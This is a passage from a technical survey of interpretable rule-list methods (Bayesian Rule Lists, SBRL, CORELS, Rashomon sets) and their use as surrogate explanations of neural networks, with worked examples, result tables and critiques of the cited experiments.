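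The 2013 version adjusted the likelihood for imbalanced data. Letham and colleagues worried that the many patients without strokes would dominate, leaving a list with only the default prediction of "no stroke". They multiplied each class's counts by the number of classes divided by that class's frequency. With 14% strokes, each stroke patient counted as about 14 patients and each other patient as about 2.3. This balances the classes but also quadruples the effective size of the dataset, which may partly explain why the prior needed a strength of 700. The 2015 likelihood uses the unweighted counts.

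### Searching through lists

Scoring one list is quick, but scoring all of them is impossible. About 2,200 candidates can form roughly $10^{20}$ ordered lists of six rules. Letham and colleagues therefore sample lists from the posterior with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which takes a random walk from list to list and visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. From a current list of $k$ rules, each step proposes one of three changes, selected at random:

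1. Move a rule to another position. Each possible move has probability $1/(k(k-1))$.
2. Add an unused candidate at any position. Each possible addition has probability $1/((|\mathcal{A}|-k)(k+1))$.
3. Remove a rule. Each possible removal has probability $1/k$.

If $d$ is the current list and $d^*$ the proposed one, the walk goes to $d^*$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\;\frac{p(d^*\mid\text{data})\;Q(d\mid d^*)}{p(d\mid\text{data})\;Q(d^*\mid d)}\right)$$

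and otherwise stays where it is. $Q(d^*\mid d)$ is the probability of proposing $d^*$ from $d$. The formula needs only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so the impossible sum over all lists cancels out.

In the 20-case example, the walk might start at the empty list. An addition proposes the good rule with probability 1/10, while a removal from the one-rule list always leads back to the empty list. The fraction is therefore 6.5 × 1/(1/10) = 65, so the walk always accepts the good rule when it is proposed, but accepts its removal only one time in 65. Because only a tenth of additions propose the rule, the one-rule list appears about 6.5 times as often as the empty list over a long walk, which matches the posterior odds.

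A walk can also get stuck among mediocre lists. To detect this, Letham and colleagues ran three walks from independent random starting lists and discarded the first half of each. They accepted the result only when the scores varied about as much between walks as within each walk. On the stroke data, this took 50,000 steps in four of five runs and 100,000 in the fifth. Earlier researchers had sampled decision trees in a similar way, but the space of trees is much larger, and walks through it get stuck more easily.

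### Choosing one list

A reader needs a single list. The 2013 version of BRL used the most probable one, and *Decision Rules* still describes BRL this way. By 2015 Letham and colleagues had rejected this choice because the most probable list can be much shorter than the data indicate.

Suppose one two-rule list has a posterior probability of 10%, and the remaining 90% is spread over thousands of lists with five or six rules, none of which exceeds 1%. The two-rule list is the most probable single list, but the odds are nine to one that the right length is five or six. A short list can easily be the most probable one because there are fewer short lists to share the probability.

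BRL-point, the revised choice, first computes the average number of rules per list and the average number of conditions per rule over all the sampled lists. It then considers only lists whose length is the average rounded down or up and whose average rule size is in the matching range, and selects the most probable. In the example, the average length is a little over five, so BRL-point returns a list with five or six rules. This list is a reasonable representative of the posterior, though its probability may be tiny.

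### Simulated lists and tic-tac-toe

Letham and colleagues tested whether the method could recover a rule list that had generated the data. They used 600 artificial datasets with between 100 and 5,000 cases. Each dataset had 100 candidate rules, and each rule applied to a random half of the cases. They picked five rules at random as the true list, gave each its own outcome probability, and drew the labels accordingly. They scored the sampled lists by how many rules one would have to add, remove or substitute to reach the true list. As the number of cases grew, the posterior concentrated on the true list.

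Few cases reach the lower rules of a list, just as few reach the lower splits of a tree. If every rule applies to half the cases that reach it, the fifth rule applies to only one case in 32, which is about three cases out of 100 or 156 out of 5,000. Letham and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier simulation, in 2013, with 1,000 features and a true list of ten lines. With little data, the list was too short, but many of the top rules were already in place. From 4,000 cases upward, the most probable list was the true one.

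Tic-tac-toe is a similar test without randomness. The dataset contains every possible final board, and the task is to determine whether player X has won. There are eight ways to win, one for each line of three squares, so a list with eight three-condition rules and a default can classify every board correctly. On all five train-and-test splits, BRL found those eight rules and had an accuracy of 1.00. C5.0 reached 0.94 and CART 0.90, although a decision tree can also represent the answer perfectly. Any single square gives little information about who won, so a greedy program has little to guide its first splits. Random forests reached 0.99, and a Bayesian method for sampling trees only 0.71.

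Letham and colleagues set $\lambda = 8$ and $\eta = 3$ in this test, matching the number and size of the winning lines. This choice of prior may have helped, but the 2013 version also scored 1.00 with a generic prior whose strength they chose by cross-validation. The advantage over greedy trees seems to come from mining whole antecedents and then searching over their order.

Both tests favour the method because the true answer in each is a short list. On four ordinary datasets in the 2013 paper, the lists did about as well as the alternatives but not better. Letham and colleagues report 81% accuracy on mammograms, the same as random forests, and 82% on census incomes, where logistic regression and boosted trees both reached 85%.

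### Predicting strokes

The main experiment used insurance records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, of whom 1,786 had a stroke within a year of diagnosis. Letham and colleagues set $\lambda = 3$ and $\eta = 1$ to get lists about as complex as CHADS2. They split the patients into five parts, then trained a list on each combination of four parts and tested it on the fifth. One of the five resulting lists follows.

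| | Antecedent | One-year stroke risk | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| if | hemiplegia and age over 60 | 58.9% | 53.8–63.8% |
| else if | cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% | 44.8–50.7% |
| else if | transient ischaemic attack | 23.8% | 19.5–28.4% |
| else if | blocked or narrowed carotid artery without infarction | 15.8% | 12.2–19.6% |
| else if | altered state of consciousness and age over 60 | 16.0% | 12.2–20.2% |
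| else if | age 70 or under | 4.6% | 3.9–5.4% |
| else | (none: default rule) | 8.7% | 7.9–9.6% |

Hemiplegia is paralysis of one side of the body, often caused by a severe stroke. A cerebrovascular disorder here indicates an earlier stroke, and a transient ischaemic attack is a "mini-stroke". The first three rules sort patients by the severity of their stroke history, and the others add arterial disease and age, which doctors already knew to be risk factors. The list has six rules above the default, although the expected number under the prior was three, so the data outweighed the prior.

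The 2015 experiment probably also mined the two classes separately. The first rule's interval is ten points wide at a risk of 58.9%, which implies that about 370 patients satisfy its antecedent. That is less than 4% of the roughly 10,000 in the training set, too few to pass a 10% minimum support over all patients. About 15% of the stroke patients satisfy the antecedent, so it passes among them.

As in the Titanic list, each line covers only people left over from the lines above, so the 15.8% for carotid disease should be compared with the risk in that group, not the overall rate of 14%. The list published in 2013 made this easier by printing, at each line, the risk among everyone who reached it. In that list, the risk was 7.8% among everyone who reached the carotid disease line and 16.4% among those who had the disease. In the list above, the risk rises again at the fifth line and the last.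 Wang and Rudin's *Falling Rule Lists* (2014) extends the model so that risk must decrease from top to bottom, which puts the most urgent patients first.

Letham and colleagues compared the methods by AUC, the probability that a random stroke patient gets a higher predicted risk than a random patient without a stroke, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. CHA2DS2-VASc extends CHADS2 with three more risk factors. BRL-post averages over all the sampled lists.

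| Method | AUC | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| BRL-post | 0.775 | 21.5 |
| Random forests | 0.774 | 698.6 |
| Logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.05 |
| BRL-point | 0.756 | 21.5 |
| Support vector machine | 0.753 | 302.9 |
| CHADS2 | 0.721 | none |
| CART | 0.704 | 12.6 |
| C5.0 | 0.704 | 2.6 |
| CHA2DS2-VASc | 0.677 | none |

BRL-point closed about two thirds of the gap between CHADS2 and random forests with a list of seven lines, and it clearly beat both tree programs. These are good results for so short a model, but the comparison with CHADS2 is not quite even. The rule lists were trained on patients from the same database as the test patients, whereas CHADS2 was developed on a different, much smaller group and was not refitted. The experiment doesn't show how well the lists would predict strokes in another health system.

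Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability, also deserves more attention than it got. It was more accurate than BRL-point and took three seconds to train. Letham and colleagues did not count it among the readable methods, presumably because it can give weights to many of the 4,148 features. But the version they used pushes many weights to zero, and they don't report how many nonzero weights were left.

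BRL-point's advantage over CHADS2 was smaller in separate experiments on women and men. Among 8,368 women, BRL-point had an AUC of 0.747, against 0.717 for CHADS2. Among 4,218 men, the AUCs were 0.738 and 0.730, a difference well within the variation between test splits.

### Averaging over many lists

BRL-post predicts with every sampled list at once. For a new patient, it takes the risk from each list and averages these risks, weighted by the lists' posterior probabilities:

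$$p(y=l\mid x,\text{data}) = \sum_{d} p(y=l\mid x,d,\text{data})\;p(d\mid\text{data}).$$

On the stroke data this raised the AUC from 0.756 to 0.775. Part of the gain probably comes from breaking ties. The list above can give only seven different risks, so two 75-year-old patients who reach the default both get 8.7%, even if only one has heart failure. Another list in the posterior may have a rule for heart failure, and averaging then ranks the patient with heart failure higher.

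A more general reason to average over lists is that relying on one treats it as certainly correct, even though the data may barely distinguish it from thousands of others. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues argue in *Bayesian model averaging* (1999) that ignoring this uncertainty makes predictions overconfident, and give examples in which averaging predicts new data better. Fragoso and Louzada (2015) cite a result that averaging also lowers the expected penalty under a logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes giving a low probability to something that happens.

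But averaging over a posterior does not always help. Domingos (1997), in *Bayesian Model Averaging in Rule Induction*, tried it on four kinds of rule-learning problem. In two, it was less accurate than simpler ways of combining rules. In the other two, it usually gave the same result as the single best rule, because nearly all the weight went to one model even when others were almost as accurate. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, replied that this is how the method should behave. The method assumes that exactly one model generated all the data, and the weights express only uncertainty about which one. With enough data, a model with a 19.99% error rate will receive all the weight and one with a 20% error rate will receive none.

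According to Minka's account, BRL-post should gain most when data are scarce, and the stroke results loosely fit this. The gain over BRL-point was 0.019 for all patients and 0.018 for women, but 0.040 for men, the smallest group. This pattern is only suggestive because the results varied so much between test splits. Still, averaging helped, which means that even data from 10,000 patients were not enough to identify a single list.

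Letham and colleagues acknowledge that many different lists may predict almost equally well. On the Titanic data, for example, the 2013 version produced a list with two rules and a default, while the 2015 version added a rule for first class. The antecedents overlapped substantially across the five stroke experiments, which suggests more stability than decision trees usually have. Letham and colleagues recommend the full posterior for anyone who needs predictions that hardly change when the data change slightly.

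Nobody can read BRL-post as a single list, because each prediction comes from thousands of lists. Letham and colleagues suggest predicting with the full posterior and showing the user several individual lists as example explanations. But a patient's averaged risk can differ from the risk on any list shown, so these lists would only approximate the model that made the prediction. Only BRL-point is the replacement for opaque models that they set out to build, and its AUC on the stroke data is 0.019 lower than that of BRL-post.

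## Faster and provably optimal rule lists, 2015 onwards

The sampler that Letham and colleagues published in 2015 took about 21 minutes for each training set of stroke patients, and agreement between its three random walks did not guarantee that they had found the best list. Later researchers made each step of the search much faster and found a way to prove, under a simpler scoring method, that no better list exists.

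### Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists

*Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists* (Yang, Rudin and Seltzer, 2017) keeps the BRL prior and likelihood. Its program, SBRL, is faster, but it looks for the single most probable list instead of trying to describe the whole posterior. Letham and colleagues had rejected this approach because the most probable list can be too short.

Most of the computing time goes into finding which rule catches which case. SBRL stores a string of bits for each antecedent, with a 1 for every case that satisfies it. If the first antecedent in a list has the string 11010010 and the second has 01110001, the second rule catches the cases where its bit is 1 and the first one's is 0, which gives 00100001. A processor can do this for many cases at once, and the string for a million cases takes only 128 KB. When the search changes one rule, SBRL recomputes only the rules below it, which roughly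 halves the running time.

On census data, with the same rules and the same number of steps (20,000), the new program was more than 100 times faster than the original. Part of this gain comes from rewriting Python code in C. The comparison measures time per step, not how many steps the walk needs to find a good list.

Yang and colleagues also proved two bounds that shrink the search. One limits the length of the most probable list. In the earlier example with 20 cases and ten candidate rules, the empty list has a likelihood of 1/3,527,160. No list can have a likelihood above 1, and the prior makes any particular five-rule list 3,628,800 times less probable than the empty one. Even a five-rule list with a likelihood of 1 would therefore have a lower posterior probability than the empty list, so the search can stop at four rules.

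The other bound rules out lists by their first few rules. It is the score a list would reach if the cases left over after those rules were sorted perfectly. If that score is lower than the best found so far, no list with that beginning can be the most probable. In the same example, the useless rule catches six positive and four negative cases, which contributes 1/2,310. The five positive and five negative cases left over can contribute at most 1/6 × 1/6, so the total is at most 1/83,160. The good rule alone gives 1/54,450, and the prior favours shorter lists, so no list that begins with the useless rule can be the most probable. SBRL applies this test to the first rule each time it starts a new walk, which made the search ten times faster in some cases.

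The running times below are for 20 walks of 5,000 steps on the first two datasets.

| Dataset | SBRL (seconds) | CART (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone customers (7,043) | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| Census incomes (45,121 people) | 18 | 0.8 |
| US census (1,000,000 people, about 1,000 candidate rules) | 2,700 | 2,000 |
| US census (about 50,000 people and 50,000 candidate rules) | 9,000 | 84 |

SBRL had a higher AUC than CART on both versions of the US census task (0.940 against 0.886, and 0.925 against 0.906). On census incomes, it ranked people better than CART and C4.5 and slightly worse than several opaque models. It also classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous with no errors on test data, using a list of eight rules and a default that took about nine seconds to learn.

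### Proving that a list is optimal

SBRL can discard bad lists, but it can't prove that the list it returns is the best. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, made a proof feasible by simplifying the score. Their program, CORELS, predicts a class at each line instead of a probability, and minimises

$$R(d) = \text{error}(d) + \lambda K,$$

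where error is the share of training cases that list $d$ misclassifies and $K$ is its number of rules, not counting the default. Here $\lambda$ is the price of a rule, not the expected length as in BRL. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases.

CORELS uses branch and bound. It starts from the empty list, extends promising beginnings by one rule at a time, and discards a beginning once it can prove that no extension will win. The proof is short. Suppose a beginning has $K$ rules, which misclassify a share $\ell_p$ of all cases. Those cases stay with these rules whatever comes below, so no later rule can correct the mistakes. Later rules can at best remove every error among the remaining cases, and each of them costs $\lambda$. Any list that extends this beginning therefore satisfies

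$$R \;\ge\; \ell_p + \lambda(K+1).$$

If the right-hand side is at least as large as the best score so far, CORELS can discard every extension at once.

The 20-case example shows how this produces a certificate of optimality. There are 11 positive and 9 negative cases, $\lambda$ is 0.05 (equal to the penalty for one error), and there are now three candidate rules. Rule A covers nine positive cases and one negative, B covers six positive and four negative, and C covers two positive and two negative. Of the cases that A does not cover, B covers one positive and three negative, and C covers one positive and one negative.

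| Beginning | Errors of these rules | Score with a default added | Lowest possible score of any extension | Best score so far | Extend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | yes |
| A | 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | yes |
| B | 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | no |
| C | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | no |
| A, B | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | no |
| A, C | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | no |

No lists are left to extend, so the list "if A then positive, else negative" is optimal. The search scored only six of the 16 lists that three rules can form.

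A similar argument sets the minimum support, which is arbitrary in BRL. Deleting a rule removes its penalty of $\lambda$ and raises the error by at most the share of cases that the rule classified correctly. Every rule in an optimal list must therefore classify at least a share $\lambda$ of the cases correctly, so the mining step can skip antecedents that hold for a smaller share without losing the optimum. Reordering the first few rules doesn't change which cases they catch between them, so CORELS keeps only the most accurate order. When cases have identical features but different labels, any list must get some of them wrong, and CORELS adds these unavoidable errors to its bound.

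Angelino and colleagues tested the program on 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, predicting who would face a new charge within two years. With $\lambda = 0.005$, a typical optimal list was:

| | Antecedent | New charge? |
|---|---|---|
| if | age 18–20 and male | yes |
| else if | age 21–22 and 2–3 prior offences | yes |
| else if | more than 3 prior offences | yes |
| else | (none: default rule) | no |

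The lists were right for 66.5% of people in the test data. COMPAS, a proprietary risk score based on more than 130 questions, was right for 66.0%. CORELS had the advantage of training on people from the same county, but it still needed only three features to match COMPAS.

There are about 25 billion ways to order up to five of the 122 candidate rules. CORELS checked 28 million beginnings of lists in about 36 seconds on a laptop. It usually found the best list within a second or so and spent the rest of the time proving that the list was optimal. Without the bound for identical cases, the search ran out of memory after more than two hours.

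Proving that a rule list is optimal takes much longer as the penalty per rule, $\lambda$, shrinks. On a dataset of police stops with 46 candidate rules, the running time rose from 0.6 seconds at $\lambda = 0.04$ to 70 seconds at 0.01 and 27 minutes at 0.0025. Large pools of candidate rules also slow the search. In *Neurosymbolic Association Rule Mining from Tabular Data*, reducing one pool from 275,003 candidates to 1,409 made CORELS about 240 times faster and raised its accuracy from 85.4% to 87.3%. More candidates shouldn't worsen the result of an exact search on its own training data, so the larger pool probably caused overfitting or made the search stop before it finished.

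A certificate applies only to the training data, the pool of candidates and the chosen $\lambda$. It does not imply better predictions. On the Florida data, Angelino and colleagues found no significant difference in test accuracy between CORELS and the other methods, including SBRL and greedy trees. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) notes that greedy methods are often close to the optimum when it can be computed.

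The certificate of optimality may be more useful for explaining a network. If the labels are the network's outputs, the error in the formula is one minus fidelity. Low fidelity can't be due to a poor search, because no list built from those candidates with that length penalty would have done better on those inputs. Either the candidates are wrong for the task or a short list can't capture the network's behaviour.

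### Other rule models

Several related models also serve as surrogates, including falling rule lists, which are harder to optimise than ordinary lists. Deleting one rule changes the probabilities below it and can break their decreasing order, so even the support bound of CORELS fails for falling rule lists.

In 2016, Wang, Rudin and colleagues introduced Bayesian rule sets, which contain rules for the positive class only. Wang's *Multi-value Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification with Feature-Efficient Representations* (2018) describes a version whose conditions can list several values. One rule can then cover people who are "married or divorced" and live in any of four states, which would otherwise take eight rules. The prior favours few, short rules that reuse the same features. The likelihood depends only on how many positive and negative cases the whole set covers and how many it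 leaves out, so a rule set gives just two probabilities, however many rules it has.

Wang searches for a good set with simulated annealing, a random search that accepts fewer bad moves over time. At each step, the program picks a misclassified case. If the set missed a positive case, the program widens the set by adding a rule, adding a value or removing a condition. If the set wrongly covers a negative case, the program removes a rule or adds a condition. The program raises the minimum support for new rules as it finds better sets, which narrows the search further.

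Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) proposed interpretable decision sets, which can have rules for each class. Their method uses submodular optimisation, which applies when each added rule brings less benefit the more rules there already are. This property guarantees a limit on how far simple search methods can fall short of the optimum. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (Antony, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property to guarantee coverage, the share of cases to which some rule applies, and reports average coverage more than 2.5 times that of the next best method.

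CLASSY (Proença and van Leeuwen, 2020) chooses the rule list that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the list and then the labels given the list. This is close to the Bayesian approach, because an event with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to describe. In the 20-case example, the labels take 21.8 bits without the good rule and 15.7 with it. Naming one rule out of ten takes 3.3 bits, so including the rule saves 2.7 bits overall, which corresponds to the posterior odds of 6.5 found earlier.

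Recent work has focused more on exact methods than on Bayesian sampling. Vidal and Ferry describe programs that minimise the total number of conditions instead of the number of rules, and others that construct rules during the search, without a separate mining step. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, from November 2026, still cites the 2015 and 2017 papers for Bayesian rule lists.

### Learning from a sample

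Exact methods become slow on very large datasets. Pellegrina and Vandin (2024), in *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling*, run an exact program such as CORELS on a random sample and prove how much this can cost. If $R^*$ is the best possible score on the full data, their method returns a list with a score of at most

$$R^* + \varepsilon\max(R^*,\theta)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where the user chooses $\varepsilon$, $\theta$ and $\delta$. The sample size depends on these numbers, the number of features and the permitted size of the list, but not on the size of the dataset.

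Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no features and a list may have three rules with two conditions each. With $\theta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, Pellegrina and Vandin's formula requires about 9,300 cases. If the best list scores 0.1 or less, the list found from these cases is at most 0.05 worse, with 95% confidence. Reducing this margin to 0.01 requires about 167,000 cases. In their experiments, they found nearly optimal lists up to 100 times faster than exact methods did on the full data. The same kind of calculation could indicate how many inputs a network must label for a surrogate fitted to them to be close to the best available.

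### Many lists fit almost equally well

Many other rule lists may be nearly as accurate as a provably optimal one. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (Mata, Kanamori and Arimura, 2022) extends CORELS to find every list whose error is within a chosen distance of the best. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

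They used the Florida data, with 6,489 people for training, 64 candidate antecedents and at most two rules plus a default. The best list was wrong for 34.8% of people. Among the lists with an error rate within one percentage point of that, one gave a different prediction from the best list for 11% of people. For 29% of people, at least one of these lists contradicted the best list, so their prediction depends on which of these similarly accurate lists is used.

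Lists can also differ in the features they use. Mata and colleagues show one list that predicts a new charge with 62.5% accuracy, mainly from juvenile felonies and having more than three prior offences. Another, with 60.9% accuracy, uses sex, age and any juvenile crime. The two lists make different predictions for 32.5% of people.

The full enumeration found 23,354 lists, but this count exaggerates the problem because it includes lists with errors up to 15 points above the best. Always predicting "no" is only 10 points worse than the best list, so it falls within that tolerance. A tolerance of nine points excludes it and leaves 5,679 lists.

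Multiplicity is easy to overlook when a program returns only one list. Angelino and colleagues found nearly the same optimal rules in all ten of their training sets, but any two of those sets shared about 89% of their cases, so the same list could keep winning even if others did almost as well.

Sampling from a BRL posterior also reveals rival lists. Given enough data, however, the posterior concentrates on one list, as Minka explained, whereas an enumeration with a fixed tolerance keeps every list that is nearly as accurate. This matters for surrogates because a network can label as many inputs as one likes, so the posterior could become almost certain about one list even when others have nearly the same fidelity. Someone could pick among those lists to make an unfair model look fair, as *Fairwashing* (2019) warns.

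High fidelity limits how much the predictions of competing rule lists can differ. If two lists each match the network on 95% of inputs, they agree with each other on at least 90%. They can still use different features, especially when those features usually occur together, and we can't tell from their fidelity scores which of those features the network relies on.

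## Fitting rules to a network's answers, 2017 onwards

Once SBRL could learn a good rule list in seconds or minutes, it became practical to fit one to a neural network's answers. *RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) did this for doctors, bank staff and other experts who have to work with classifiers but know little about machine learning. Like TREPAN, it uses the network as an oracle that labels new inputs, but it produces a Bayesian rule list.

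### RuleMatrix

The program needs a trained network and the network's training inputs. It works in six steps:

1. Estimate the distribution of the training inputs.
2. Draw new inputs from that distribution, as many as the user wants.
3. Run them through the network and record its answers.
4. Cut numerical features into ranges, adding a cut-off only if it saves more bits in describing the labels than it costs to state.
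5. Mine candidate antecedents with FP-Growth.
6. Fit a rule list to the network's answers with SBRL.

The first step is more careful than TREPAN's. TREPAN draws each feature separately, whereas RuleMatrix copies the frequency of each combination of categorical features. If no training case is both male and pregnant, no generated input will be either. For the numerical features, drawing an input amounts to picking a random training case with the same categorical values and adding random noise to each number. The noise for feature $i$ has standard deviation

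$$\sigma_i\left(\frac{(c+2)\,n}{4}\right)^{-1/(c+4)},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the feature's own standard deviation, $n$ the number of training cases and $c$ the number of numerical features.

This noise can be large. For one of the datasets, on diabetes among Pima women, with 576 training cases and eight numerical features, the noise has a standard deviation about 55% as large as each feature's. The program adds noise to each feature independently, so a correlation of 0.8 among the real patients drops to about 0.62 among the generated ones. The network therefore labels many generated patients that are less plausible than the real ones.

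Ming and colleagues fitted rule lists to networks with one, two and four hidden layers. They measured fidelity on test data and averaged it over ten runs.

| Dataset | One hidden layer | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 95.5% | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| Wine | 93.1% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Iris | 96.3% | 97.9% | 94.7% |
| Pima (diabetes) | 89.6% | 89.9% | 89.5% |
| Abalone (four classes) | 88.5% | 88.6% | 86.8% |
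| Bank Marketing | 96.4% | 92.1% | 89.1% |
| Adult (census incomes) | 95.0% | 94.8% | 93.2% |

As the networks got deeper, fidelity fell by seven points on Bank Marketing and by about two on Adult, but hardly changed on Breast Cancer or Pima. A deeper network can draw a more complicated boundary between the classes, and is more likely to do so when trained on a large dataset, which would explain this pattern. But the paper doesn't report how accurate these networks were, so the deeper ones may simply have overfitted.

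The Bank Marketing figures also need a baseline. About 88% of the customers in that dataset turned down the bank's offer. If the experiment kept this balance and the four-layer network predicted "no" about as often, a list with no rules that always predicted "no" would have a fidelity of about 88%, and the fitted list would barely improve on it.

In a separate experiment, Ming and colleagues used a network with four hidden layers of 50 units and varied the number of generated inputs from a quarter of the training set's size to eight times its size. More inputs raised fidelity but also caused what they describe as dramatic growth in list length. They advise starting with as many generated inputs as training cases and adding more until the fidelity is good enough or the list passes a limit of about 60 rules. They expect that a complicated network could require hundreds of rules for acceptable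 fidelity.

A list of 60 rules is hard to read as text, so RuleMatrix displays it as a grid with a row for each rule and a column for each feature. Next to each rule, it shows the fidelity on the cases that reach that rule and how often the network is wrong about them. These figures are more useful than a single average because they show which rules a reader should distrust.

The authors used the display to improve a network on the diabetes data. The list, which had 22 rules and 91% fidelity, showed that the network almost always answered "no" for patients under 32 who were not very overweight. They filtered out the easy cases and found 62 older patients for whom the network was right only 56% of the time. They gave these patients extra weight in training, and average test accuracy rose from 72.4% to 75.5%, or about six more correct answers on a test set of 192 patients. The filtering also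 relied on the network's true error rate, so the improvement was only partly due to the rules.

In a user study, nine people each answered 12 questions about a list of 20 rules for another diabetes network. They got 103 of the 108 answers right, taking about 15 minutes on average. The study shows that people can read the grid after some training. It had no comparison group using a plain text list, and most questions were about the rules or the display, so it provides little evidence of how well participants understood the network.

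### What the posterior means when a network supplies the labels

In the stroke study, the posterior was spread over many lists because the data were limited. Anyone fitting a surrogate can remove this kind of uncertainty by querying the network more, which takes some computing time.

In the earlier example with 20 cases, including the rule made the likelihood about 65 times higher. Suppose that the labels came from a network and that 20 more queries give the same proportions. The rule now covers 18 positive and two negative cases, the default covers four and 16, and the ratio becomes

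$$\frac{\dfrac{18!\,2!}{21!}\times\dfrac{4!\,16!}{21!}}{\dfrac{22!\,18!}{41!}}\approx 11{,}450.$$

With 100 candidate rules, the posterior odds for the rule rise from 0.65 after 20 queries to about 115 after 40.

A list can have a posterior probability close to 1 even if the network doesn't work like the list. As Minka pointed out about averaging, the method assumes that one of the candidates generated the labels, but usually no short list reproduces a network's answers exactly. A list with 80% fidelity can have a posterior probability of 99.9% if the alternatives are slightly worse.

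That certainty also applies only to the query distribution, and a different distribution could favour a different list. In RuleMatrix, the query distribution is an estimate. Drawing 5,000 inputs from an estimate based on 576 diabetes patients makes the posterior more certain but adds no information about the patient population.

The probabilities in the list change their meaning too. After 40 queries, the rule in the example predicts "positive" with probability 19/22, or 86%. This figure estimates the share of generated inputs reaching that line for which the network answers "positive". It doesn't measure the network's confidence, since the network always gives the same answer to the same input, let alone the chance that a patient is ill. For the other 14%, the network gives the opposite answer for reasons that the rule doesn't capture. More queries will narrow the credible interval around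 86% but won't explain those cases.

The prior also does less to keep lists short as queries accumulate, because the penalty for a rule stays fixed while the evidence for it grows. Suppose there are again 100 candidate rules, the network answers "yes" for 5% of inputs, and one candidate splits the inputs into two halves with 4% and 6% "yes" answers.

| Queries | Likelihood ratio in favour of the rule | Posterior odds | Gain in fidelity |
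|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 | none |
| 10,000 | 430 | 4.3 | none |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 3 × 10⁴¹ | none |

The most likely answer is "no" in both halves, so the rule never changes the list's answer and can't raise its fidelity. It does describe a real difference in how often the network outputs "yes", but a list could fill up with rules like this, which is probably part of why the lists in RuleMatrix grew so quickly.

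Ming and colleagues chose SBRL partly because its prior lets the user set a preferred length. With enough queries, that setting has little influence, and the length depends mainly on the number of queries. CORELS avoids the problem because its penalty for each rule is a fixed fraction of the inputs, so doubling every count doesn't change how the lists rank. This approach seems better suited to surrogates, since the length of an explanation should depend on what a reader can use and not on how long the program ran.

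### Separate rules for subgroups

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, also fitted Bayesian rule lists to a network, but only as a baseline for their own method, MUSE. MUSE produces a two-level decision set. The outer conditions define subgroups, such as smokers over 50, and the inner rules describe the network's answers within each subgroup. Users can choose the features that define the subgroups. For example, a doctor can choose exercise and smoking to see how a depression classifier treats people with different habits.

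The program mines candidate conditions and then searches for a set of rules with a high total score. The score rewards fidelity and coverage, and penalises long rules, rules that overlap, and features that appear at both levels. In the experiments, an explanation could have at most 20 rules and five subgroups, with up to seven conditions at each level of a rule. The search adds, removes and swaps rules, and Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that its result has at least about a fifth of the best possible score. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the score subtracts each penalty from a huge worst-case value and adds the difference. Even an empty explanation therefore scores close to the maximum unless the weights are very uneven.

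The main test used a five-layer network trained on the health records of about 33,000 people, some of whom had depression. MUSE reached about 80% fidelity with an average of ten conditions per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20. Even rules with ten conditions are not easy to read. MUSE and single-level decision sets also reached a given fidelity with fewer rules than Bayesian rule lists did.

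In a user study, 33 people each saw one of three kinds of explanation and answered five questions. Another 11 people saw MUSE explanations built around the features in each question.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian rule list | 83.7% | 369 seconds |
| Single-level decision set | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| MUSE, built around the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |

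If the 33 people were evenly divided, the difference in accuracy between MUSE and the rule list was about six answers out of 55. The difference in time is more impressive, and it fits the argument that a line in a rule list only makes sense together with all the lines above it. But Lakkaraju and colleagues made the rule lists hard to read by using MUSE's upper limits of 20 rules and seven conditions as the expected values in the BRL prior, where Letham and colleagues had used three rules and one condition. They also marked answers against the explanation, not the network, so participants could have earned full marks with a readable but unfaithful explanation.

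Bertini, who co-wrote RuleMatrix, later moved away from flat lists as well, in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022). The method fits a random forest to a classifier's answers and treats each path in its trees as a possible rule. It keeps the rules that reach a minimum fidelity, then chooses a small set that covers as many inputs as possible. With a minimum fidelity of 85%, about 15 rules covered nearly every training input on most of the ten datasets tested. As the minimum rose towards 90%, coverage dropped sharply on all ten. The method makes each rule fairly reliable but leaves some of the network's behaviour undescribed.

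### Rules for a single case

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) extended this idea to explain one answer at a time. Their earlier method, LIME, approximates a classifier around a single case with a weighted sum of features. The weights don't indicate how far from that case they still apply, so people easily extend them to cases where they are wrong. An anchor is a rule whose conditions specify which cases it applies to.

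Formally, let $x$ be the case, $f$ the network and $D$ a distribution of altered versions of $x$. A rule $A$ that holds for $x$ is an anchor if

$$\Pr_{z\sim D(\cdot\mid A)}\bigl[f(z)=f(x)\bigr]\ge\tau,$$

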